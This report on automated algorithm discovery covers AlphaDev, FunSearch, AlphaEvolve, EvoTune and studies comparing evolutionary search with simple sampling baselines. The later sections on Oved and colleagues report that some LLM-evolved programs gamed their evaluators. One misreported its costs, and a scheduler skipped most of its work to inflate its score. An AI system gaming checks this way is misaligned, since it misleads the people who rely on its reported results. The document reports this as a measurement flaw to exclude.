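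Once AlphaDev-S started from a good human sorting network, it matched AlphaDev on three, four and five items with less computation. Ullrich and Hack list its search times as 0.4 seconds for three items and 0.6 seconds for four, compared with 6 and 30 minutes for AlphaDev. Much of the success in Hillis's experiment also came from a good starting point.

On lists of varying length, AlphaDev found faster programs than the random search, AlphaDev-S, even when the random search had this head start. Their different goals may partly explain this. Timing the program after every random change would have taken too long, so AlphaDev-S minimized length, which is a poor guide to speed for these routines. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of a better search from the benefit of a better score.

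### Shorter and faster programs

Mankowitz and colleagues wrote that they had proved by brute force that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort 3". The proof covered roughly 10^32 programs and took more than three days. Neri (2023) then presented two shorter programs in *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*.

Neri's first program has 14 instructions and uses a loop, so the processor may run some of them more than once. The second has 15 instructions and no branches. It makes three comparisons, combines the results into a number, and uses that number to look up where each item belongs. Neri later added a correction saying that the 15-instruction program works only on non-negative numbers. It reads a processor flag that treats the numbers as unsigned, so a negative number is treated as a very large positive one.

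The 14-instruction program refutes the claim as written. Ullrich and Hack did confirm a narrower version, that 17 instructions is the minimum for programs made only of copies, comparisons and conditional moves. They presume that the brute-force search used only these types of instruction.

Neri also challenged AlphaDev on speed. A plain C++ version of the ordinary three-comparator network ran 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's routine, depending on the compiler and processor. Two recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's routine has. Neri thinks someone had very likely written this code before.

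### An exhaustive search on a notebook

Ullrich and Hack replaced reinforcement learning with a systematic search. Their program also adds one instruction at a time, but it tracks what the registers hold for every possible ordering of the input. It drops a partial program if any number has disappeared from the registers, since no later instruction can bring it back. If two partial programs leave the same register contents, it keeps only one, much as Harder's program reused results for equivalent sets of sequences. In its fastest setting, it also drops partial programs that have made less progress than the best one so far, at the risk of losing some good solutions.

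| Items | Ullrich and Hack, notebook | AlphaDev, AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | 11 minutes | about 17.5 hours |

This is roughly a hundredfold speed-up for five items, and a larger one for fewer items. The comparison is not exact, because Ullrich and Hack couldn't run AlphaDev and used its published times instead, and their program started with the numbers already in registers. They also built more knowledge of sorting into the search. AlphaDev still did better than the general-purpose methods they tested, none of which produced a correct four-item routine.

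Using a slower setting that discards no possible solution, the program took two weeks to prove that no routine can sort four items in 19 instructions, not counting loads and stores. The minimum is therefore 20, or 28 with the eight loads and stores. AlphaDev's routine and the standard five-comparator network are both that long, so the standard four-item routine could not have been shortened with these instructions.

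Ullrich and Hack listed all 5,602 programs of the minimum length for sorting three items and timed them. The table gives some of their results in milliseconds, for each routine alone and as part of a larger sort.

| Three-item routine | Alone | In quicksort | In merge sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest from the full list | 5.8 | 759 | 1,223 |
| Handwritten C++ with simple swaps | 6.6 | 778 | 1,318 |
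| AlphaDev | 6.7 | 787 | 1,297 |
| Neri | 7.1 | 776 | 1,220 |
| C++ standard sort function | 29.0 | 810 | 1,359 |

AlphaDev's routine is faster than Neri's when run alone but slower inside both larger sorts. The slowest of the 5,602 programs took 10.9 milliseconds alone, almost twice as long as the fastest, even though they all have the same number of instructions. At this scale, the order of the instructions can affect speed more than removing one of them.

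Some of those programs probably fail on lists with repeated numbers. Ullrich and Hack tested only lists without repeats and wrongly argued that this was sufficient. If the last step of the swap move left A and B alone when the spare value equaled B, the routine would still sort all six orderings of three different numbers, but it would turn 2, 1, 1 into 2, 1, 2. The proof for four items still holds, because a routine that sorts every list must also sort lists without repeats.

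The choice of instructions mattered more than the search did. Processors also have instructions that return the smaller or larger of two numbers. An ordinary three-item sorting network written with these took 5.29 milliseconds, less than the best of the 5,602 programs. A search using the same instructions found a program that took 4.57 milliseconds. AlphaDev could not have found either program, because its search space did not include those instructions.

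### What happened to the code

Gelmi (2022) offered AlphaDev's routines to LLVM in January 2022 in *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. Klauser (2022) added them to the library on April 8, fourteen months before DeepMind's announcement. For five items, the library used a 43-instruction version because it produced more efficient C++ code than the 42-instruction one.

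By the time of the announcement, the newest version of the library was probably not using the new routines. The library runs branch-free code only for simple numbers in ordinary ascending or descending order, and a test decides whether a sort qualifies. Kutenin (2024), a Google engineer who worked on the library's sorting code, explains in the discussion of *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit* that a change on February 1, 2023 accidentally made ordinary sorts fail this test, which switched off the branch-free method for splitting lists. Kutenin doesn't mention the small sorts, but LLVM's older code used the same test to choose the three-item routine, so the mistake should have switched that off too. Programs built with earlier versions would have kept the new routines.

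Klauser (2024) fixed the test in August 2024 as part of a general clean-up. Complaints followed within weeks. Di Bella (2024) reported that sorting 300 or fewer items had become about 20 percent slower. Kornienko (2024) put the slowdown at 5 to 25 percent, depending on the machine, and found that sorting more than 5,000 items had become 1.3 to 2 times as fast. Kornienko wrote that this improvement was irrelevant to Google because its production code sorted shorter lists.

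LLVM withdrew the change on September 20 and restored it on October 30, judging it beneficial overall. Kutenin had found that the slowdown affected floating-point numbers, which are slightly harder to move without branches, but not integer lists under 100 items. These figures cover all the branch-free code, so they don't show how much AlphaDev's routines contributed.

The swap move is still in recent versions of the library, once in the three-item sort and three times in the five-item sort. The four-item sort uses the standard network. Text and anything else that isn't a simple number still go through functions with branches.

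LLVM's developers got a much larger gain by changing the method used in another of the library's functions, its stable sort, which keeps equal items in their original order. They switched it to radix sort for integers, which made it up to ten times faster, according to LLVM's change log. Radix sort, a decades-old method, groups numbers by their digits instead of comparing them, so the proven limit on sorting by comparison doesn't apply.

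## What changes when a language model proposes the changes?

A language model can change several lines of a program at once without breaking it, which random edits rarely do. This lets a search improve programs hundreds of lines long, sometimes after trying only thousands of candidates. Google DeepMind built two systems that search this way, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve. FunSearch beat the best known solution to a famous problem in combinatorics. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the standard method since 1969 had needed 49. Nobody appears to have used the new method to save time in practice yet.

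### Edits that fit together

The language models in these systems learn to predict text from a huge number of examples, including a great deal of code, so the programs they write resemble programs that people write. These programs mostly refer to variables that exist and give each function the inputs it takes.

In one edit, AlphaEvolve replaced Adam, a standard routine for adjusting numbers step by step, with AdamW, a variant with an extra setting. The replacement works only if one line passes the setting to the routine and another line, elsewhere in the file, gives it a value. The first change alone makes the program crash, and the second alone does nothing. A random search would have to make both changes by luck, but a language model can write both lines in one answer because they usually appear together in the code it learned from.

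Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues introduced FunSearch in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In a supplement, they replaced the language model with random edits on a problem where the best possible score was 3,003. They gave the random edits a lot of help, using rules that respected Python's structure and tuning meant to bring some of FunSearch's best programs within reach. None of the five random-edit runs got past 2,763, even after more than 50 million programs. With the language model, two of five runs reached 3,003 within 2.5 million programs. The random edits still did better than the researchers had expected, so the rest of FunSearch must contribute a good deal too.

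### How FunSearch works

FunSearch's best-known result is about cap sets. A cap set is a collection of lists of the same length, whose digits are all 0, 1 or 2, in which no three lists add up to zero in every position. In these sums, 3 and 6 count as 0. For example, the two-digit lists 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Adding 02 would break the rule, because 00, 01 and 02 add up to 03, which counts as 00. No cap set of two-digit lists has more than four members. Mathematicians know the exact maximum size only for lists of up to six digits.

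FunSearch evolves a priority function instead of searching for the cap set directly. The researchers wrote a fixed program, the skeleton, that ranks all the lists with this function and then adds them to the set in that order, skipping any that would break the rule. The first version of the function gives every list the same priority, so the skeleton takes the lists in the order they come. If that is numerical order, forwards or backwards, it ends up with every list that can be made from the same two of the three digits. For lists of eight digits, that makes 2^8 = 256 lists.

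The search then repeats these steps:

1. **Program store.** The store holds working priority functions and their scores. It divides them into islands, which are populations that evolve separately.
2. **Choice of parents.** FunSearch picks an island and draws two programs from it, with better odds for programs that are short or have high scores.
3. **Prompt.** It puts both programs into one text, the worse one first, and labels them version 0 and version 1. The text ends with the heading of version 2 and nothing below it.
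4. **Proposed program.** The language model continues the text, which means writing version 2.
5. **Evaluator.** The evaluator runs the skeleton with the new function and counts the lists in the resulting cap set. It throws out programs that crash, take too long or break the rule.
6. **Return to the store.** The surviving program joins the store with its score. Every so often, FunSearch empties the worst half of the islands and restarts each one with a copy of a top program from a better island.

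Like Hillis's grid, the islands are meant to stop one early success from taking over. Showing the model two parents is a loose form of crossover, and the model also mutates them in the same step. In tests on the problem with a top score of 3,003, FunSearch did much worse without the skeleton or when every prompt contained only the original program.

### Four runs out of 140

FunSearch found a cap set of 512 lists of eight digits, beating the previous record of 496, but only 4 of 140 runs found it. At that rate, ten runs would have about a one in four chance of finding it at least once. Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, call this a reproducibility problem and want researchers to report the whole spread of their results, not just the best one.

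The cap set can be verified despite the low success rate. For any two lists, exactly one third list would break the rule, so a computer can confirm the result by checking 130,816 pairs. But the low success rate makes the search more expensive. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that one two-day run on a related problem, with two million programs, would cost $800 to $1,400 on rented machines. If the cap-set runs cost about the same, all 140 together cost about $110,000 to $200,000.

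FunSearch was more reliable on that related problem, which concerns how fast cap sets can grow as the number of digits increases. The largest cap set grows roughly as C^n, and mathematicians know only that C lies between certain limits. All 15 runs improved on the earlier lower limit, which was 2.2180. One early find raised it to 2.2184. The researchers then read the program behind it and noticed that it treated the digits symmetrically, so they restricted later searches to symmetric solutions. These gave the largest improvement to the lower limit in 20 years. A person could do this because FunSearch returns a short program that explains how to build the solution. (FunSearch also found new rules for packing items into bins.)

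### AlphaEvolve

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a larger successor and compare it with FunSearch:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code it changes | One Python function, 10 to 20 lines | Whole files in any language, up to hundreds of lines |
| Testing one candidate | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many machines or AI chips |
| Candidates needed | Millions | Thousands |
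| Language model | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Large, with better results from better models |
| Scores | One | One or several |

AlphaEvolve's user marks which parts of a program may change and supplies an evaluator. The system's store of programs also has islands, and is designed to keep good programs of many different kinds, so an unusual program can survive alongside a higher-scoring one. For each proposal, the system picks one parent program to change and several others as inspiration.

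The prompt contains these programs with their scores and any background the user provides, such as a research paper. It can also contain advice on how to improve the code, which the language model writes and AlphaEvolve evolves in a separate store. In the 2025 version, the faster of two Google Gemini models wrote most of the proposals, and the stronger one occasionally added better ones. A proposal is usually a set of edits, each giving the exact lines to find and their replacements. The evaluator starts with tests that need little compute and runs the more demanding ones only on candidates that pass. The scored program then goes into the program store.

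Novikov and colleagues tested what each part of AlphaEvolve contributes by removing one part at a time and running the system on the matrix problem. In one version, every prompt started from the original program. Three others left out the background, the evolved advice or the larger model, and a fifth could change only a single function. All five did worse than the full system with the same computing budget. The first two also did worse on a problem about packing spheres. Each result averages only three runs, and the tests compare AlphaEvolve only with weakened versions of itself.

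The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75 percent of them and beat it on about 20 percent. Some of the improvements are very small. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one, which is one more than the old record. On a problem posed by Paul Erdős, it improved a bound in the sixth decimal place.

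People still did a lot of the work. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve set records and advised on how to present them to the system. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out the constraints and scores that led it to valid solutions.

### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

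A matrix is a grid of numbers. To multiply two 2×2 matrices in the ordinary way, you combine each row of the first with each column of the second, which takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. The table shows his method for a first matrix, A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and a second, B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). In the table, a12 is the entry in row 1, column 2 of A.

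| Product | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | a11 × (b12 − b22) | 1 × −2 = −2 |
| p2 | (a11 + a12) × b22 | 3 × 8 = 24 |
| p3 | (a21 + a22) × b11 | 7 × 5 = 35 |
| p4 | (a12 − a22) × (b21 + b22) | −2 × 15 = −30 |
| p5 | (a11 + a22) × (b11 + b22) | 5 × 13 = 65 |
| p6 | a22 × (b21 − b11) | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| p7 | (a21 − a11) × (b11 + b12) | 2 × 11 = 22 |

Adding and subtracting these gives the answer. The top row is p5 + p4 − p2 + p6 = 19 and p1 + p2 = 22. The bottom row is p3 + p6 = 43 and p5 + p7 + p1 − p3 = 50. The ordinary method gives the same numbers, for example 1×6 + 2×8 = 22.

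Strassen's method uses more additions than the ordinary one, so it wouldn't be worth using when the entries are single numbers. But the entries can also be matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes seven block products with seven multiplications each, or 49 in total. When larger matrices are split repeatedly, the number of multiplications grows as n^2.807, compared with n^3 for the ordinary method.

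The method can't assume that xy equals yx, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. People already knew methods for multiplying 4×4 matrices with fewer than 49 multiplications, but Novikov and colleagues point out that these don't work when the entries are themselves matrices.

AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system from 2022, used reinforcement learning to search for better ways to multiply matrices, much as AlphaDev later did for sorting code. It found a method for 4×4 matrices that uses 47 multiplications, but only for arithmetic with just two numbers, 0 and 1, where 1 + 1 = 0. In that arithmetic, any term that appears twice cancels out, and adding is the same as subtracting. A formula that relies on these cancellations can give wrong answers with ordinary numbers.

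### How AlphaEvolve got to 48

A method with 48 multiplications is a table of 2,304 coefficients. For each multiplication, 16 coefficients determine how to combine the entries of the first matrix, 16 do the same for the second, and 16 determine where to add the result. The coefficients have to satisfy 4,096 equations.

AlphaEvolve found these coefficients indirectly, by evolving a program that searches for them. It started from a standard program that adjusts the coefficients little by little to reduce the error. Candidate programs scored better if they found methods with fewer multiplications, and if they succeeded from more of their random starting points. After 15 rounds of changes, the program had gained several features, including random noise to help it escape local optima and a penalty that pushed coefficients towards whole and half numbers. The evaluator rounded the coefficients before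 checking them, so the final method is exact.

One of these evolved programs found the 48-multiplication method. Evolved programs also improved the best known count for 13 other matrix shapes. For multiplying two 3×3 matrices, they only matched the record of 23 multiplications, set in 1976.

The new method saves one multiplication in 49, and the saving compounds each time the matrices are split into smaller blocks. Matrices of size 4,096 are split six times. Strassen's method then needs 49^6 multiplications, or about 13.8 billion, while the new one needs 48^6, or about 12.2 billion, which is 12 percent fewer. The exponent falls from about 2.81 to 2.79, so the percentage saved keeps growing with matrix size.

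However, it was not a record for the exponent. *Tensor Degenerations for Matrix Multiplication* (2026) cites a 1979 paper that had already reached 2.7799 for approximate multiplication, and theorists have since lowered the exponent much further with methods that help only for impossibly large matrices.

### Was AlphaEvolve first?

AlphaEvolve's method uses complex numbers, even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three multiplications of real numbers, so for real matrices the method would be slower than Strassen's.

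*A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic, 2025) removed this obstacle about a month later. The product AB stays the same if you multiply A on the right by an invertible matrix V and B on the left by the inverse of V. Such changes turn one multiplication method into another with the same number of multiplications. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic found one that turned all the complex coefficients into fractions. Their version works in any number system where you can divide by two.

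They also mention that an earlier paper had announced a similar result. If that result is correct, Novikov and colleagues are wrong to claim that AlphaEvolve was the first to reach 48 with complex numbers. But AlphaEvolve's method led to a version for real numbers, whereas the earlier one cannot be rewritten without complex numbers, according to independent work that Dumas and colleagues cite.

### Counting the additions

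The new method uses fewer multiplications but more additions, so it doesn't necessarily take less work. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (Dumas, Pernet and colleagues, 2026) reduced the additions and similar steps for one 4×4 product from 315 to 204. Multiplying two n×n matrices then takes about 7.4 × n^2.793 operations in total, compared with about 6 × n^2.807 for the best-known refinement of Strassen's method, by Shmuel Winograd.

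By these formulas, the new method needs about 9 percent more operations in total at size 4,096, even though it uses 12 percent fewer multiplications. The two methods' totals are equal at around one million rows and columns, where a single matrix has a trillion entries. If both methods first convert the matrices into a form that requires fewer additions, the totals become equal somewhere between sizes 16,384 and 65,536.

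These figures assume that the program keeps splitting until it reaches single numbers. Practical programs usually stop much earlier and multiply the remaining blocks in the ordinary way. If a program splits matrices of size 4,096 only once, into a 4×4 grid of blocks, the new method would save about 2 percent of the arithmetic compared with two rounds of Strassen's. The time spent moving data in memory could cancel so small a saving.

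Dumas and colleagues claim no measured speed-up, and in October 2026 they still listed numerical experiments as future work. AlphaEvolve gave Google a faster matrix multiplication routine for training its models, but the speed-up came from dividing the matrices into pieces that better suit the chip.

### Open versions and a model that learns from the search

AlphaEvolve's code was not public, so others built their own versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve as later open systems. Another, *CodeEvolve* (2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems, and beat OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine with the same budget. So outsiders can reproduce a good part of what AlphaEvolve does, at least on problems where its answers are already public and they know what score to aim for.

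In all the systems so far, the language model stays the same during the search, so its earlier attempts can improve its next program only through what the prompt includes. Surina, Mansouri and colleagues (2025) tried to change this in *Algorithm Discovery with LLMs* with EvoTune, a system that alternates between search and training.

EvoTune's search phase works much like FunSearch. For training, EvoTune takes several answers to the same prompt, pairs better programs with worse ones or working programs with broken ones, and adjusts the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely. This training tends to make a model's answers more alike, which is bad for a search, so the method penalizes the model for losing its original variety. Each round of training starts from the original model and uses good programs from the whole search, so progress builds up in the store of programs rather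 than through one trained model improving on the last.

Surina and colleagues tested EvoTune with three small language models on three problems: packing bins, planning a short route through many cities, and fitting blocks into a grid. They ran each combination ten times, with up to 22,400 programs per run. In every combination, the 50 best programs from EvoTune were better on average than those from a FunSearch-style search, and the gap usually grew as the search went on. Both methods were allowed the same number of programs, but the comparison doesn't count the computing power EvoTune uses for training. The researchers also found it fairly easy to raise the average score but harder to improve the best programs, which are the goal of the search.

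### From a research system to a $28 experiment

On July 9, 2026, Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that a customer must supply a starting program and an evaluator, which can run on the customer's own machines. The logistics company FM Logistic reports a 10.4 percent improvement in its warehouse routes. Klarna, a payments company, says it tried nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks and doubled the speed of one of its largest training pipelines. These figures come from a product announcement, and outsiders can't check them. Peran and colleagues complain that outsiders can't check AlphaEvolve's results inside Google either.

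A much smaller experiment is easier to check. For *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) wrote a search loop in about 400 lines of Python and ran it overnight on a home computer. The task was to place a given number of circles of any size in a square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The loop keeps only the best program so far. In each round, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 receives that program, its scores and the last 12 ideas, and writes a complete replacement. A checker that shares no code with the program confirms that the circles fit.

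After 15 rounds and $27.72 in model costs, Sander had beaten ten records on Packomania, a website that has collected the best known packings since 1998. The new packings were 2.4 to 5.4 percent better than the old ones, and Packomania accepted them.

According to Sander's log, however, the starting program had already beaten all ten records in round zero, before the first call to the language model. The model's changes then raised the total score over 12 test cases from 59.39 to 59.98, about 1 percent. More than three quarters of the improvement over the old records came from the starting program.

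The old records were also weak. The record for 102 circles was lower than the one for 101, so adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing would have beaten it. The same trick would have beaten the records for 103, 105 and 106. For 26 and 32 circles, the loop matched or came within a millionth of the existing records, but didn't beat either.

The model contributed real ideas, such as starting from a honeycomb pattern. Nearly all of its improvement came from the first $5 of spending, and the remaining $23 added only 0.02 to the total. When Sander tried the same approach on a harder set of optimization problems, the model failed to produce working code 75 percent of the time.

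## Do the gains come from evolution, the model or the computing power?

On many of the problems tested so far, most of the result seems to come from using a capable model and making many attempts. When researchers gave simple methods the same model and budget as an evolutionary search, the simple methods often matched it or came within a few percent. Building on earlier finds helps a lot on some problems, but repeatedly editing the best program so far may provide much of that benefit.

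### Separating the three explanations

Suppose a system like AlphaEvolve breaks a record after trying 10,000 programs. Evolution may explain the result, because the system selected good programs and built on them. Or the language model may have been able to write the winning program from the task description alone. The computing power may also explain it, because with 10,000 attempts, one may turn out unusually well even if most are mediocre.

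To measure how much evolution contributes, researchers can compare it with independent sampling, which has the same model write each program from scratch and keeps the best one. Both methods need the same task description, evaluator and budget, and enough repeats to average out luck. Researchers can then measure the model's contribution by changing the model while keeping the search fixed, and the effect of more attempts by changing the budget.

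The developers' own tests of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve suggest that both the model and evolution matter, but AlphaEvolve's results averaged only three runs each.

### Two simple baselines

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve, an open system modeled on AlphaEvolve, with two much simpler methods. One was independent sampling. The other, sequential sampling, also starts with a batch of independent programs, but then shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran without crashing, asks for a new batch, and repeats this for a few rounds. Both methods use scores only to pick the best program at the end, not to decide what the model sees.

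The researchers tested each method on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, with a budget of $20 of model use per problem. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, but ShinkaEvolve mixed cheaper versions with the strongest one.

| Problem | Better score | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
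| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | Higher | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | Lower | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
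| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance | Lower | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, and independent sampling did so on four. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help, so its scores are only a reference point. Its biggest lead is on the sphere problem, but evolution alone can't explain that lead, because ShinkaEvolve also uses evolution and did worst there.

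Gideoni and colleagues could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Their results are good evidence that ShinkaEvolve has no large, general advantage over the simple methods, but they don't show that the simple methods are better.

The researchers found a similar pattern on other tasks. On ten optimization problems from programming contests, with 50 programs per method, both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. In ten machine learning competitions with a 24-hour limit, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six. Independent sampling beat AIDE on only two, so showing the model earlier programs probably helped in these competitions.

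How people set up the problem often mattered more than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing contains expert hints, and with it all three test runs reached the system's published score. With a plain prompt, only one of three did. On the uncertainty inequality, all three methods had improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a larger class of functions, and all three reached 0.3482, a further improvement more than ten times as large as the first.

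### What more attempts buy

More attempts raise the best score, but by less and less. If scores followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected best score would rise like this:

| Independent attempts | Expected best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 |

Going from a thousand attempts to a million takes a thousand times as much computing power but adds only half of what the first thousand attempts gained, because high scores quickly become rare. About one draw in 740 lands more than three standard deviations above the mean, one in 32,000 more than four, and one in 3.5 million more than five.

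Real scores can flatten out even sooner, because many problems have a maximum score. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) collected and scored 114 independent programs for one task. Their mean score was 0.764, with a standard deviation of 0.074. If the scores were normally distributed, the expected best of 15 would be about 0.89, but it was actually 0.846.

Smith's task was to find the short DNA patterns that particular proteins bind to. Smith had built an agent program that made a language model follow the scientific method. Before each change, the model wrote down a hypothesis and a numerical prediction, and afterwards it compared the prediction with the result. This produced a program that scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, a standard tool. (These scores use a different set of tests.)

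To test whether the scientific method produced the gains, Smith ran ten versions of the loop, most of them with some part removed. Each version had ten runs of 15 attempts, which Smith compared with the best of 15 independent draws. Seven of the ten versions did not beat the independent draws. The full version averaged 0.794, well below the independent draws, and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write.

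The most successful version gave the model only the task, a way to test programs, a starting program and its own last attempt. It scored 0.890, but its advantage disappeared on separate genomic data, where its best program scored 0.874, compared with 0.876 for the best independent draw. Smith concludes that agents like this mostly extract what the model learned in training. That is a broad conclusion to draw from one task, one model and 15 attempts per run, though the evidence against the elaborate version is strong.

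### Rankings that depend on the budget

A search returns only its best program, so the spread of its results matters as well as their average. A method that usually does badly but occasionally does very well can come first when the best of many runs is kept, even if it looks worst in a single run.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Evolution or Illusion?* with three open systems: OpenEvolve; AdaEvolve, which adjusts how widely it explores; and EvoX, which changes its own rule for choosing parents. They ran each system 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 steps per run, using OpenAI's GPT-5 mini throughout. Papers in this field usually report one run, and sometimes up to three.

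One task, Cloudcast, is to plan cheap ways to copy data between cloud data centers. The table shows the average score of a single run and the best score from all forty runs. Higher scores are better.

| System | One run | Best of forty runs |
|---|---|---|
| AdaEvolve | 1.50 (first) | 1.59 (second) |
| OpenEvolve | 1.33 (second) | 1.52 (third) |
| EvoX | 1.19 (third) | 1.82 (first) |

EvoX went from last to first on Cloudcast, but the same team later found that its top program there had misreported its costs. With such programs excluded, EvoX and AdaEvolve had about the same lead over independent sampling, so misreporting may partly explain EvoX's rise.

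The Heilbronn triangle problem is a cleaner example, because its evaluator checks the answers properly. The task is to place points inside a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. AdaEvolve scored higher when each system had one run (0.0304 to 0.0296), but EvoX scored higher when each had forty (0.0352 to 0.0350). The second gap is tiny, but a paper that reported only one run of each system would have named AdaEvolve the winner instead of EvoX.

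The best way to divide a fixed number of steps into runs also varied. Given 800 steps on Prism, a task about scheduling the computers that serve language models, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 steps and OpenEvolve with 36 runs of 22. Scores on Prism hardly differ, though, so this example is weak evidence. The researchers found no way to predict the best split without doing the runs.

### Counting tokens instead of programs

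Comparisons usually give each method the same number of programs, but an evolved program takes more tokens than an independently sampled one because its prompt also includes earlier programs. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed their 600 runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* and found that an evolved program took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, while an independently sampled one took 4,000 to 6,000, or about a sixth as many on average.

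They then compared each system with a pool of 8,000 independent samples per task, using equal numbers of tokens and excluding programs that exploited flaws in the evaluators. The table shows how much higher the evolutionary search scored.

| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangles | 28% | 27% | 23% |
| Cloudcast | 5% | −1% | 5% |
| Circle packing | 4% | 1% | 4% |
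| Transaction scheduling | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Prism | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evolution's lead was 5 percent or less in 12 of the 15 comparisons. The paper attributes much of evolution's apparent advantage to comparing methods at equal numbers of programs, but its own figures suggest a smaller effect, because the lead was already 5 percent or less in 11 of the 15 comparisons made that way. Excluding the exploits changed the results much more. For example, AdaEvolve's apparent fivefold lead on transaction scheduling came from a scheduler that skipped most of its work.

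A small percentage can also be a big difference. On circle packing, where people compete for records in the fourth decimal place and beyond, a 4 percent lead means that independent sampling reached only about 2.53. In tests by Gideoni and colleagues, every method reached at least 2.632, including independent sampling with a different model and prompt. The choice of model and prompt can therefore matter as much as whether the search evolves anything.

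The size of evolution's advantage also depends on the model. Oved and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the two mathematical tasks with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. But when they repeated the other three tasks with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution's lead grew to between 53 and 59 percent on Cloudcast and was 15 to 25 percent on transaction scheduling. The split of credit between evolution and the model therefore isn't fixed.

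### When building on earlier finds helps

Suppose a good program needs five separate improvements, and the model gets each one right in one attempt out of ten. A program written from scratch will contain all five about once in 100,000 attempts. If a search keeps each improvement it finds, it needs about ten attempts per improvement, or 50 in total.

This works only if each improvement raises the score by itself. Otherwise the search can get stuck at a local optimum, and programs written from scratch may do better because they start somewhere else. Evolution also adds little if the model learned a complete solution in training and can write all five improvements at once. Oved and colleagues explain their results similarly, saying that editing a good program keeps producing gains on the Heilbronn problem, while writing a new one is almost as good on the other tasks.

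A search can benefit from building on earlier results without keeping a population of programs. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, had a model generate hundreds of edits to its best program so far, kept the best result and repeated. With a small open model, this slightly beat the best published score for packing 26 circles after 7,168 edits and less than five hours on eight AI chips. Independent edits to the original program did worse on average. The method also found the best solution in their tests on Erdős's overlap problem, but on sums and differences of sets it did no better than independent edits. They also tried storing multiple programs, encouraging variety and combining solutions, and found that none of these was necessary on these problems. They ran each method only three times per problem.

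Other evidence counts against elaborate designs. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) compared 30 search strategies with equal budgets. According to *AgentDiscover* (2026), none was reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems, and the full OpenEvolve method came last. The comparison didn't include independent sampling, so it is evidence about the added complexity, not about evolution as a whole.

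Evolution did have a moderate advantage in Pirazzini and Lange (2026), *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares Using Language Models*. Least squares is a standard way of fitting a formula to data by minimizing the squared errors. The researchers used ShinkaEvolve to look for faster least-squares programs and compared the result with the best of 200 independent samples. The evolved program was 16 percent faster than the best sample on one type of data (1.71 times the starting program's speed, compared with 1.48 times) and 15 percent faster on another.

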